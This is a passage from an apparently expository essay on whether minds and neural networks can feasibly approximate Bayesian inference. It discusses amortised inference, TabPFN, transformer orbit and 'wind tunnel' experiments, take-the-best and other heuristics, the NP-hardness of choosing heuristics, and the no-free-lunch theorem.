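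$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(h,e)}\left[-\log q_\phi(h \mid e)\right]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable settings and the average runs over simulated problems. *ZEUS* (2025) notes, for a loss of this kind, that minimising it is equivalent to minimising the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This is the forward divergence, which is usually hard to minimise. Simulation makes it feasible, since each simulated hypothesis is a random draw from the posterior for the evidence that came with it.

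Amortised inference also makes better use of simulations than rejection sampling, because every simulated case contributes to training. But if the evidence consists of 30 findings, any particular pattern of them will rarely appear in training, so the network has to extrapolate from similar patterns. This works only if similar evidence tends to have similar implications.

Training also cannot remove the hardness that comes from cryptography. A designer can use a one-way function $f$ to generate as many pairs of $s$ and $f(s)$ as she likes, where $s$ is a string. If a network trained on these pairs in a feasible time could usually recover $s$ from $f(s)$, then training and running it would be an efficient way to reverse $f$, so $f$ would not be one-way.

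### Why accuracy depends on frequency

*Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, uses the term *amortisation gap* for the accuracy lost by using one shared function instead of solving each problem separately. Because the objective is an average, accuracy drops more on some problems than on others.

Suppose a network handles positive tests from the screening clinic and from a specialist clinic where 30 per cent of patients have cancer. The exact posteriors are 7.5 per cent and 77 per cent. If the network is too small to take account of the clinic as well as the test result, it has to give one answer for both. The answer with the lowest average penalty is the average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each clinic's patients come up.

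| Share of positive tests from the screening clinic | Network's answer | Error for screening patients | Error for specialist patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 14 per cent | 7 points | 63 points |
| 10 per cent | 70 per cent | 63 points | 7 points |

The diseases, the test and the size of the network are the same in both rows. Only the frequency of the two kinds of question differs, and the network is badly wrong about whichever kind is rare. A slightly larger network could answer both correctly. But a network that is too small for its whole range of problems has to treat some different cases alike, and its average error is lowest when those cases are rare.

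One remedy is to use the network only for a first guess. The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes systems that give a fast amortised answer first, then refine it with slower inference when the situation is new, the image is ambiguous or accuracy is especially important. This can close the gap, but it brings back the slower method's extra time and computation, and the system has to detect when a case is unusual.

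### Two opposite errors in human judgement

People make errors with probabilities that seem to contradict each other. In some experiments they give too little weight to the prior, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In others they give too little weight to the evidence, which they call conservatism. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, a textbook, describes both errors with one formula:

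$$\log(\text{reported odds}) = \alpha \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)} + \beta \log \frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not } h)}$$

For an exact Bayesian, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. At the screening clinic, someone who halves the weight of the prior ($\beta = 0.5$) puts the probability of cancer at 45 per cent, which looks like a large over-reaction to the test. Someone who halves the weight of the evidence ($\alpha = 0.5$) puts it below 3 per cent.

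*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) explains both errors as results of amortisation. In this theory, the brain learns a *recognition model*, a function from questions to probabilities that comes as close as possible to the true posteriors on average. Because the model has limited resources, it is more accurate on common questions than on rare ones.

The direction of the error then depends on the learner's past problems. If the base rates in those problems varied widely but the evidence was always weak, a small recognition model would learn mainly to track the base rates, and would later under-react to strong evidence. If the base rates were all similar but the strength of the evidence varied, the same model would learn to track the evidence and neglect the base rates. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of questions in an experiment,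 and found that they could systematically control which of the two errors people made.

This experiment matters because we can learn little from people's correct answers about how they reached them. *Meta-learned models of cognition* argues that a network trained on many tasks can reproduce any behaviour that a Bayesian model can, so evidence for learned inference has to come mainly from mistakes.

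Conservatism alone would not be strong evidence either, because there is a simpler explanation. The textbook shows that if changing one's beliefs has a cost, which grows with the divergence of the new belief from the prior, the best affordable belief follows Bayes' rule with a weakened likelihood:

$$q(h \mid e) \propto P(e \mid h)^{1/(1+\lambda)}\, P(h)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty on updating. The formula fits experiments in which people guess which of two urns a marble came from and the experimenter states all the probabilities. A meta-analysis of these experiments found that both weights were below 1, though the prior's weight was close to 1. But the formula always gives the prior its full weight, so it can't explain base-rate neglect. It also doesn't explain why the mix of earlier questions should matter.

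People also seem to reuse answers from a few moments before. In an experiment reported in Dasgupta (2019), *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, 80 people saw a cue such as "table" and judged the probability of also finding an object whose name starts with C. Mentioning typical examples ("chair, computer, curtain") raised their estimates by about 14 points, and mentioning odd ones ("cannon, cow, canoe") lowered them by about 15. When the next question was about objects starting with C or R, roughly 5 points of each bias remained. The carry-over was weaker when the second question was unrelated to the first, so people weren't merely repeating a similar number. In another experiment, the bias carried over to a similar cue but not detectably to a dissimilar one, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

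### Training on invented tables

Networks can also amortise learning from a whole dataset. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced *prior-data fitted networks*, which work like this:

1. A designer writes a program that generates random datasets. This program is the prior.
2. The program generates a dataset and hides one of its labels, such as whether a given patient recovered.
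3. A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, predicts the hidden label from the rest of the dataset, and training adjusts it using the same logarithmic penalty as before.
4. After a great many invented datasets, a user gives the network a real dataset and a new case. It outputs probabilities for the missing label in a single pass, with no further training.

The target is the *posterior predictive* distribution,

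$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid D)$$

which is the probability of label $y$ for a new case $x$ given the dataset $D$, averaged over all the hypotheses in the prior. On two standard kinds of Bayesian model, the networks approximated it orders of magnitude faster than either the No-U-Turn Sampler or variational inference.

TabPFN applies this method to ordinary tables of rows and columns. Its prior consists of random *structural causal models*, which resemble Bayesian networks in that the program computes each variable from its parents and some noise. The first version, from 2023, handled tables of up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns and could only sort cases into categories. The second, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, handled 10,000 rows and 500 columns and could also predict quantities. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), it was the first network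 of its kind to outperform tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. (These programs, which combine many small decision trees, had been the default for such data for decades.)

The current version, TabPFN-3.5, was released in September 2026 and takes up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by its developer Prior Labs, reports that the best variant ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, and beat the best conventional rival in 96 per cent of comparisons. Users can usually exceed the size limits, as *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out, but large tables are slow to process because computing time grows with the square of the number of rows beyond about 128,000.

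These figures come from the developer, and other results are less one-sided. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the previous version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosted tree program, on clinical data. TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher on a small diabetes dataset (0.842 to 0.828, a difference well within the margin of error). It scored clearly lower on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 to 0.819) and eICU (0.759 to 0.792).

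### Does a broader prior make the network general?

TabPFN is evidence against one version of the premise that feasible methods rely on domain-specific structure. The same network can predict loan defaults and hospital deaths. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applied it without retraining to energetic materials, a class that includes explosives, and TabPFN took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost. Its training data contained only synthetic tables and covered none of these subjects.

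The network relies on assumptions about how the table was produced. A study by Lennart Purucker and colleagues, which Prior Labs summarises, found that earlier networks of this kind excelled when the test rows came from the same source as the training rows, but fell behind tuned conventional models when the test rows came from a new group, such as a different hospital, or from a later date. They also fell behind on tables with very many rows or columns, and on columns containing text or very many categories.

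Prior Labs responded by changing the prior to generate more realistic examples of wide tables, columns with many categories, and data whose test rows come from a different group. The new version did better on all of these. But Prior Labs also redesigned the input encoding and made the network several times larger, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the prior. Conventional neural networks, when tuned and averaged over several models, still led on grouped, time-ordered and large datasets, though TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on grouped and time-ordered tables of up to 100,000 rows.

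Broadening the prior seems to extend coverage to more kinds of process, not more subjects. For TabPFN, new patients from the same hospital and new patients from another hospital are different domains, while credit and explosives may be the same one. This domain-dependence is less worrying than relying on knowledge of chess openings, because a few kinds of process may account for data in hundreds of subjects.

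A broad prior doesn't guarantee that inference is feasible. Even if the designer used random computer programs as the prior, which would cover almost any pattern, the network couldn't predict the blinking light. A broad prior can also make the network's limited capacity a bigger problem, because the same settings have to work for more kinds of dataset.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

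Many networks learn from sequences without anyone choosing an explicit prior. They predict the next item, and researchers hope this forces them to learn how the world that produced the sequence works. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with planetary orbits.

They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws, and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable settings to predict each next position. Its predictions for unfamiliar solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they move next. Had the network learned to use these quantities?

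Vafa and colleagues tested how the network extrapolated from small amounts of new data. They gave it 100 small training tasks, each with a simple function of the Newtonian quantities as the correct answer. A network that already organised orbits by those quantities should have given similar answers for physically similar situations. Instead, its answers often differed between such situations, and it often gave similar answers for situations that were physically different.

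They also trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs.

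Missing information may explain part of this failure. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that the planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so even an exact Bayesian would learn little about that mass, and therefore about the force, from the orbit alone. But this can't explain why three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, since the network receives the positions of both bodies.

The board game Othello shows more clearly what such networks learn instead. After training on the moves of millions of games, the networks chose a legal next move about 90 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had kept enough information about the board for its original task, but had lost some of the rest.

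In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so at the start of training the codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion of these codes, the network's internal map of space was poor, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, so it couldn't represent distances accurately enough to compute forces from them.

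Liu and colleagues gave a transformer plain coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. On a simpler dataset with one planet and a fixed sun, it learned to continue the ellipse that fitted the earlier positions, much as Kepler would have. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, they found Newtonian forces in its internal representations. Smoothness, stability and dependence on the recent past are general assumptions that hold in most of physics. But Liu and colleagues chose them knowing what the network was supposed to find, and fitting ellipses had already worked well for predicting orbits.

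### When transformers match the exact answer

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested transformers on problems with a known posterior. They call these problems "Bayesian wind tunnels", after the tunnels engineers use to test aircraft under controlled conditions.

In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The network receives some of the pairs and has to give probabilities for the next output. After 15 pairs, the exact posterior gives each of the five unused outputs a probability of 1/5. Training used only 100,000 of the roughly $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible codes, so the network couldn't have memorised them all.

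Another task resembles the chain of wet and dry days, except that the weather is hidden and the network receives only noisy signs of it. There are five hidden states, and every sequence has new probability tables. The exact answer requires updating the probabilities of the hidden states after each observation.

Small transformers, with about 2.7 million parameters each, came very close to the exact posteriors. Their average Kullback-Leibler divergence on new inputs was 0.00082 in the code task and 0.00011 in the hidden-state task. For comparison, forecasting a 52 per cent chance of heads for a fair coin gives a divergence of about 0.0008. The total variation distance reported for the hidden-state task, 0.018, is too large to be consistent with the divergence, so one of the two figures is probably wrong, but either would mean the transformers' error was small. Simpler networks of similar size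 did far worse.

Agarwal and colleagues describe this as exact Bayesian inference, though by the definition used here it is a very good approximation. They limit the claim to problems that involve eliminating hypotheses or updating a running belief, and don't extend it to choosing between models in general. Both tasks can also be solved exactly and quickly, the code task by counting the unused outputs and the hidden-state task by variable elimination.

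Other researchers have compared transformers with Bayesian methods on harder statistical models. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments in which Reuter and colleagues judged transformers against long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs. The transformers' results were often close to those of the long runs, even on datasets unlike the training data. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) also reports good agreement, but it weakened as the number of dimensions and the number of groups in the prior grew.

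*Universal priors* (2026) reports that a trained transformer's estimates were very close to the exact Bayesian estimates under its training prior. The paper argues that on inputs longer than any in training, the network acts as if it had raised the likelihood to some power before applying Bayes' rule. $\alpha$ measures this same distortion in people.

### Why both results can be right

| | Orbits (Vafa and colleagues) | Wind tunnels (Agarwal and colleagues) |
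|---|---|---|
| Training question | Where will the planet be next? | What are the probabilities, given the sequence so far? |
| Test question | What is the force on the planet? | The same as in training, with new codes or probability tables |
| Measure of success | How the network extrapolates after further training on a little data | How close its probabilities are to the exact ones |
| Result | Five different force laws, all wrong | Divergences of 0.00082 and 0.00011 |

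The orbit network also succeeded by the standard of the wind tunnels, since it predicted new orbits almost perfectly, but it failed on a different question. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test their networks on a different question about the same codes, so their results don't show whether the networks would have passed a test like Vafa's.

A network can pass one test and fail the other because the training objective rewards correct probabilities for the questions in training, however the network arrives at them. A network that forecasts orbits by extending ellipses receives the same penalty as one that computes forces if their forecasts are equally good. An exact posterior over masses, positions and velocities would have been enough to answer both questions, but training didn't require the network to learn one.

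This bears on the premise that feasible methods exploit goal-specific structure, because an agent's goals affect which questions it asks. Suppose an oncologist and a life insurer each train a small network on the same medical records. The oncologist mostly asks which tumours will respond to a drug, and the insurer mostly asks how long people will live. Each network will be most accurate on its owner's questions, and if someone asks them both about a rare cancer, they may give different probabilities from identical evidence. Their owners' goals would then have affected their beliefs, even though both networks were trained only to predict accurately. (A network trained to output actions instead of probabilities would depend on its owner's goals more directly.)

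The difference comes from limited capacity and a narrow set of training questions, and a designer can change both. A larger network trained on both sets of questions could serve the oncologist and the insurer equally well. TabPFN is a step in this direction, since Prior Labs trained it without knowing what its users would want to predict.

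## Do human heuristics work only in the environments they fit?

Some human shortcuts can be written in a few lines, which makes their assumptions easier to see than a trained network's. A fielder catches a high ball by adjusting her running so that the angle of her gaze stays constant, which brings her to where the ball lands without her calculating its path. This takes almost no computation, but only because balls in flight move in a regular way. The rule depends on the domain but not on the goal, since a spectator who wants to avoid being hit can reverse it by moving away whenever the angle stays constant.

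The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon held that rational behaviour depends on both the structure of the task and the computational limits of whoever performs it. He compared these to the blades of a pair of scissors, because studying one blade alone won't explain how scissors cut. He also thought that organisms "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough, instead of looking for the best one.

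The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed this into a theory of *ecological rationality*, in which a heuristic's rationality depends on how well it fits the environment where a person uses it. In this theory, a heuristic consists of a rule for searching for information, a rule for stopping the search and a rule for deciding (*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, 2026).

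### Deciding on a single cue

*Take-the-best* is one of the theory's main examples. Suppose a traveller wants to know whether Cologne or Magdeburg has more people. She doesn't know either population, but she knows some facts about German cities that can serve as cues.

| Cue | Validity | Cologne | Magdeburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.0 | No | No |
| Major airport | 0.9 | Yes | No |
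| State capital | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| University | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

A cue's *validity* is how often it has pointed to the larger city in the past, out of all the pairs where it favoured one of them. (The figures here are invented.) If it was right $R$ times and wrong $W$ times, its validity is

$$v = \frac{R}{R+W}$$

The traveller then proceeds as follows:

1. She goes through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
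2. She stops at the first cue that favours one city.
3. She chooses that city.

Neither city is the national capital, so she moves on to airports. Only Cologne has a major one, so she stops and answers "Cologne", which is correct by a wide margin. She never considers that Magdeburg is a state capital. With *tallying*, an even simpler heuristic, she would count the cues in favour of each city, find one for each and have to guess.

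Ignoring the remaining cues is harmless if each cue outweighs all the less important ones combined. Suppose the best weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Take-the-best then always gives the same answer as adding up all the weights. If the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 3, two lower cues together outweigh the top one, and take-the-best will sometimes choose wrongly. Either pattern could occur in geography, medicine or football, so whether the heuristic fits its environment doesn't depend on the subject.

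### Why ignoring information can help

A heuristic can be faster than a more thorough method without being less accurate. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every cue and accounts for correlations between cues. They used 20 real datasets on subjects including house prices, the sleep of mammals and the attractiveness of famous people. On the cases the methods had learned from, regression got 77 per cent right and take-the-best 75. On new cases, take-the-best got 71 per cent right and regression 68, even though take-the-best looked up fewer than a third as many cues.

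Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explained such results in 2009 by splitting a method's error into two parts. *Bias* is the error that remains on average, over many possible samples of data. *Variance* measures how much the method's answers change from one sample to another. For a numerical estimate,

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose a grower wants to estimate the average yield of a new variety of apple tree. Varieties average 50 kilograms per tree, with a standard deviation of 5 between varieties and 10 between trees of the same variety. She could always answer 50, which has no variance but some bias. She could use the average of her measurements, which has no bias but a lot of variance when she has measured few trees. Or she could use Bayes' rule to combine her average with the 50.

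| Trees measured | Squared error of always answering 50 | Squared error of the measured average | Squared error of the Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 | 7.1 |

With one tree, the fixed answer is more accurate than the measurement alone, but with ten, the measurements are more accurate. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, found the same reversal when they reanalysed the house-price data, which has 22 houses and ten cues. Take-the-best beat regression after training on 20 pairs of houses but lost after training on 100.

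In the last column of the table, the Bayesian estimate is the most accurate in both rows. This suggests that minds could gain from more complex strategies if thinking took no time or effort, contrary to what Gigerenzer and Brighton concluded.

Take-the-best learned a new order of cues for each of the 20 datasets, and the researchers tested each order on further pairs from the same dataset. The learning procedure therefore worked in many domains, but each cue order was specific to one. For example, the number of bedrooms is a good guide to the price of a house, but it doesn't help predict how long an animal sleeps.

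### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and her co-authors argue that heuristics do well because they act like strong prior beliefs, and that a more moderate prior does better still. For tallying, they start with a regression model in which each cue has an unknown weight. The prior for each weight is half of a bell curve, starting at zero, so the reasoner knows which direction each cue points but not how important it is. The width of the curve, $\eta$, controls the strength of the prior.

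If $\eta$ is very large, the prior has almost no influence and the model behaves like ordinary regression, except that no cue's weight can have the wrong sign. As $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, the data lose their influence and all the weights shrink. Because the prior treats every cue alike, the ratios between the weights approach 1. The choice between two options depends only on these ratios, so in the limit the reasoner uses tallying, which means counting the cues that favour each option.

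Take-the-best needs a different prior, which suppresses correlations between cues. As this prior gets stronger, each cue's weight comes to depend only on that cue's own record and approaches $2v - 1$, up to a scaling factor. In the city example, the airport cue would contribute 0.8 in favour of Cologne and the state-capital cue 0.6 in favour of Magdeburg. The model then follows the largest single contribution and chooses Cologne.

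This last step weakens the claim that take-the-best is just Bayesian inference with an extreme prior. The prior explains why the reasoner ignores correlations, but Parpart and colleagues add a separate decision rule to follow only the largest contribution. With the same prior and a rule that counts the contributions on each side, the model becomes tallying.

Priors of intermediate strength beat both heuristics on all 20 datasets and, in the test of tallying, for every amount of training data. Ordinary regression also beat tallying in that test, because the researchers supplied the direction of every cue, so regression could not get any of them wrong. Parpart and colleagues conclude that discarding information is rarely if ever the best policy. But they found the best strength by trying many values of $\eta$, and a person would have to find it some other way. They also leave open whether the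 brain could feasibly use the intermediate models.

Their construction makes the assumptions behind a heuristic explicit. Choosing the cues and their directions requires knowledge of one domain. The assumption that all cues matter equally, or that their correlations don't matter, could be true in many domains and false in many others. Unlike a moderate prior, a heuristic can't abandon such an assumption, however much evidence there is against it.

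### Who picks the heuristic?

A person with several heuristics needs some way to choose among them. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2019) propose that people use their limited computing resources about as well as they can. In their approach, the best method $m$ for an agent in a given environment is the one that maximises expected utility minus the cost of using it:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \left(E[U \mid m] - E[\text{cost of } m]\right)$$

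Only methods that the agent's brain can carry out are candidates.

For example, suppose a person has to choose between two answers, and her evidence makes one of them 70 per cent likely to be right. She can't compute that figure, but she can draw samples from the posterior and choose the answer that most of them favour. Each sample has a 70 per cent chance of favouring the more likely answer. She will be right 58 per cent of the time with one sample and 61 per cent with three. If a correct answer earns 100 points and she loses 3 for each sample, she should draw only one, because two more would lose her 6 points and gain her only about 3.4 on average. If a correct answer earns 1,000 points, she should draw thirteen.

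*Embodied Heuristics* (2021) objects that Simon meant bounded rationality as the study of how people actually decide when the conditions for the ideal theory don't hold, not as optimising under constraints. Finding the best method also takes computation, which a person can't repeat before every decision, so evolution, culture or learning must have done much of it already.

*Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2017) studied how hard it is to fit a set of heuristics to an environment. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) restates and extends that result. In this model, an environment is a list of situations, each with certain cues present and certain actions that would be satisfactory. A *toolbox* contains some heuristics and a selector that uses the cues to decide which heuristic to apply. Each heuristic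 is a short list of cues, with an action for each, and the agent takes the action for the first cue that applies. The toolbox's ecological rationality is the share of situations in which it leads to a satisfactory action.

Finding a limited-size toolbox of heuristics that reaches a given level of ecological rationality is NP-hard. The proof shows that choosing a few cues that together handle every situation can be as hard as choosing a few members of a social network so that everyone else knows at least one of them.

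Rich and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-hard even if a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist. It also stays hard if the agent already has one and the environment changes by only one event, situation or action. A small change in the environment can require completely reorganising the toolbox, so a process that makes one small improvement at a time can get stuck. This undermines the idea that heuristics must be easy to acquire because they are easy to use.

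The theorem covers any fixed target above zero, but low targets are not always hard to meet. If every choice has two options and exactly one is right, an agent that always picks the option that is right more often will succeed at least half the time. The hard environments for targets of 50 per cent or less must therefore have more than two options, or situations in which no option is good enough.

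Part of the difficulty also comes from requiring a heuristic to use only a few cues, which is what makes it fast. Ronald Rivest showed in 1987 that if a list of cues of any length handles every situation correctly, an agent can find such a list quickly. The agent looks for a cue for which one action is good enough in all the situations where it applies, puts it next on the list, removes those situations and repeats.

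Like Cooper's theorem about Bayesian networks, this result concerns the worst case, and the environments in which people evolved may have been easier. Rich and colleagues accept this, but say that defenders of the toolbox theory should identify what made those environments easy. They also point out that what makes a heuristic work well may not make the heuristic easy to find. For example, if famous tennis players usually win, betting on the famous player is a good rule, but the correlation doesn't explain how anyone would find that rule among all the others they might have tried.

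### Does a feasible mind need specialised modules?

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby used intractability to argue that the mind consists largely of specialised *modules*, each with assumptions suited to one kind of problem that our ancestors faced. In their view, a general-purpose reasoner with no built-in assumptions has to consider far too many possibilities. Yet people learn languages, recognise faces and detect cheats with little trouble.

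The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a related worry about *abduction*, or inferring the best explanation of some evidence. Suppose a woman comes home to a wet kitchen floor. The age of her dishwasher could be relevant, as could last night's storm or her upstairs neighbour's remark about buying an aquarium. A module with access only to facts about plumbing would never consider the aquarium, but she could never finish checking everything she knows in every combination. Fodor had done much to popularise modules, but he thought that neither they nor existing computational theories could explain abduction.

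Richard Samuels, another philosopher, replied that tractability doesn't require domain-specificity. A feasible process must limit how much information it considers at a time, but that information can come from any subject. Take-the-best, for example, stops searching at the first useful cue, whether the question is about cities or mammals. A single general mechanism can also use specialised knowledge, such as by retrieving one order of cues for house prices and another for football.

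Samuels also doubted that worst-case results can support the argument. In a passage that Rich and colleagues quote, he says researchers widely assume that almost every interesting computational problem is intractable in the worst case. If so, worst-case intractability doesn't distinguish general reasoning from the other things the mind does.

Specialising in one domain doesn't make a problem tractable either. Chess is a single domain, but nobody could search all its possible games. A modular mind also has to decide which module should handle a problem. Rich and colleagues prove that adapting a toolbox of heuristics remains NP-hard even if each heuristic always recommends one fixed action, so that all the difficulty lies in selecting which heuristic to use.

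Intractability is thus better evidence that people need assumptions about their environment than that they need a separate mechanism for each part of it. Other evidence, such as brain injuries that impair face recognition more than recognition of other objects, could still support particular modules.

### What does "the mind approximates Bayes" mean?

Many cognitive scientists accept that people can't carry out exact Bayesian inference but say the mind approximates it, or behaves as if it did. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compare this to using aerodynamics to explain how birds fly, even though birds don't calculate anything. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) examine five things this claim could mean and argue that none avoids the problem of intractability.

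| What "as if" might mean | Objection |
|---|---|
| The brain gets the Bayesian answer by some physical process other than computation | No known physical process solves NP-hard problems efficiently |
| The brain computes the answer unconsciously | Unconscious algorithms have the same limits as conscious ones |
| Evolution or learning computed the answers in advance | People face an unlimited variety of new problems, so nobody could store all the answers |
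| The brain uses a heuristic | The heuristic and the Bayesian model give different answers to infinitely many problems, so they make conflicting predictions |
| The brain computes an approximation with limited error | For many Bayesian models, this is intractable too |

The last objection and the remedy both match those in the letter by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, who would keep Bayesian models but restrict them to the conditions people normally face. Birds fly well in ordinary winds but badly in a violent storm. Similarly, a person might match the Bayesian answer on a normal range of problems but not outside it. This version of the claim can be tested, provided the researcher says what the normal range is.

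In *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij also ask modellers to define what they mean by an approximation and to prove that it is feasible within that range. Their example is a reasoner who wants the explanation that is best in the largest number of possible background circumstances. She can sample circumstances at random, find the best explanation for each and take a majority vote. This is fast if the network has low treewidth, each variable has few possible values, and the circumstances seldom change which explanation is best.

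Their evidence that people's problems are like this is indirect. Limiting treewidth helps computer programs avoid learning accidental patterns in their data, and people seem to avoid learning them too, so human belief networks may also have low treewidth. The three conditions aren't specific to any subject, so a mind that satisfied them could approximate Bayes in many domains.

*Predictive coding* is the theory that each level of a hierarchy in the brain predicts the activity of the level below and corrects itself when the prediction fails. Supporters often present it as a feasible form of Bayesian inference. In *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012) reply that its feasibility depends on how complicated the brain's causal models are. A heuristic can be both fast and close to the Bayesian answer if the models are simple, but no method can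 guarantee both if the models can have any structure. In one of their examples, an observer sees someone pick up a scalpel and has to work out whether it is Dr Jekyll, who means to heal, or Mr Hyde, who means to hurt. The answer could depend on the location, the patient's health, the weather and the person's mood, all of which may affect each other.

In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, the philosopher Arnon Levy (2023) doubts that the word "approximates" is appropriate. He says it normally applies when someone deliberately accepts a solution that is easier to compute, or when a method comes very close to the right answer under known conditions. People in most Bayesian models of the mind do neither, whereas a physicist who simulates the orbits of several planets usually does both.

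He discusses research on how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. In one prominent model, people mentally simulate the tower a few times, with some uncertainty about where the blocks are. Its creators estimated that subjects' answers were consistent with three to seven simulations, far fewer than a physicist would accept. In a later experiment by other researchers, people sometimes judged it more probable that a tower would fall *and* certain blocks would land in front of others than that it would fall at all. No coherent set of probabilities allows this. Supporters of the model suggested that people simulate only part of the scene, which might explain the error but doesn't bring the answer closer to the Bayesian one.

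In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) suspects that researchers have confused two claims. One is that an algorithm statisticians developed to approximate Bayesian inference describes people's behaviour well, and the other is that people's answers are close to the Bayesian ones. The first can be true without the second, because a statistician might run the algorithm for a million steps and a person for five. Levy considers three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with each. He thinks these problems also threaten the common research strategy of starting with the ideal solution and working down to the process in the brain. In *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018) likewise argue that the results of Bayesian cognitive science don't justify a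 realist attitude towards its models, and deny that the approach is simpler, more unifying or more rational than its rivals.

Levy's objections are strongest against the unqualified claim that people approximate Bayesian inference. If a researcher specifies a range of problems and a maximum error, as Kwisthout and van Rooij recommend, the claim has a definite meaning and may be true, even if nobody is deliberately approximating anything. But the qualified claim no longer implies that people are good at inference in general.

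Defenders of human rationality could instead say that people make the best use of limited resources. Levy replies that this changes the subject from *epistemic* rationality, which concerns what to believe given the evidence, to *instrumental* rationality, which concerns how to achieve one's goals. Unlike Bayes' rule, the formula for the best method contains a utility function. In the sampling example, raising the reward from 100 to 1,000 points changed the best number of samples from one to thirteen, so two people with the same evidence could reasonably end up with beliefs of different accuracy if one cared more about the answer. The reward changed only the number of samples, but a person's goals might also affect which possibilities she should sample, as in *utility-weighted sampling*.

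## Can one general method replace domain-specific ones?

Take-the-best suits some environments and fails in others, and finding a good set of heuristics can be NP-hard. A single method that learned well everywhere would avoid both problems. A well-known theorem seems to rule out any such method, but Ray Solomonoff apparently described one in the 1960s, at least in theory.

### No free lunch

Suppose a forager records three yes-or-no features of mushrooms: spots, gills and a ring. The features have eight possible combinations. If each combination is either edible or poisonous, there are $2^8$, or 256, possible functions from features to labels. After an expert tells her the labels of six combinations, four functions still fit, because each of the other two combinations could have either label.

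| True labels of the two unseen combinations | Accuracy of guessing "edible" for both | Accuracy of guessing "edible", then "poisonous" |
|---|---|---|
| Edible, edible | 100% | 50% |
| Edible, poisonous | 50% | 100% |
| Poisonous, edible | 50% | 0% |
| Poisonous, poisonous | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Any guess about an unseen combination matches exactly two of the four functions, so every rule's accuracy, averaged over the four, is 50 per cent. Even if all six labels fit the pattern that spotted mushrooms are poisonous, a forager who predicts that the unseen combinations follow it does no better on average than one who predicts the opposite.

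David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996. Every learning method gets half of the unseen yes-or-no cases right, on average over all possible functions. Switching to whichever method has worked best so far doesn't help, because a procedure for choosing methods is itself a learning method. Wolpert applies the result to scientists in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) and concludes that we have no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's.

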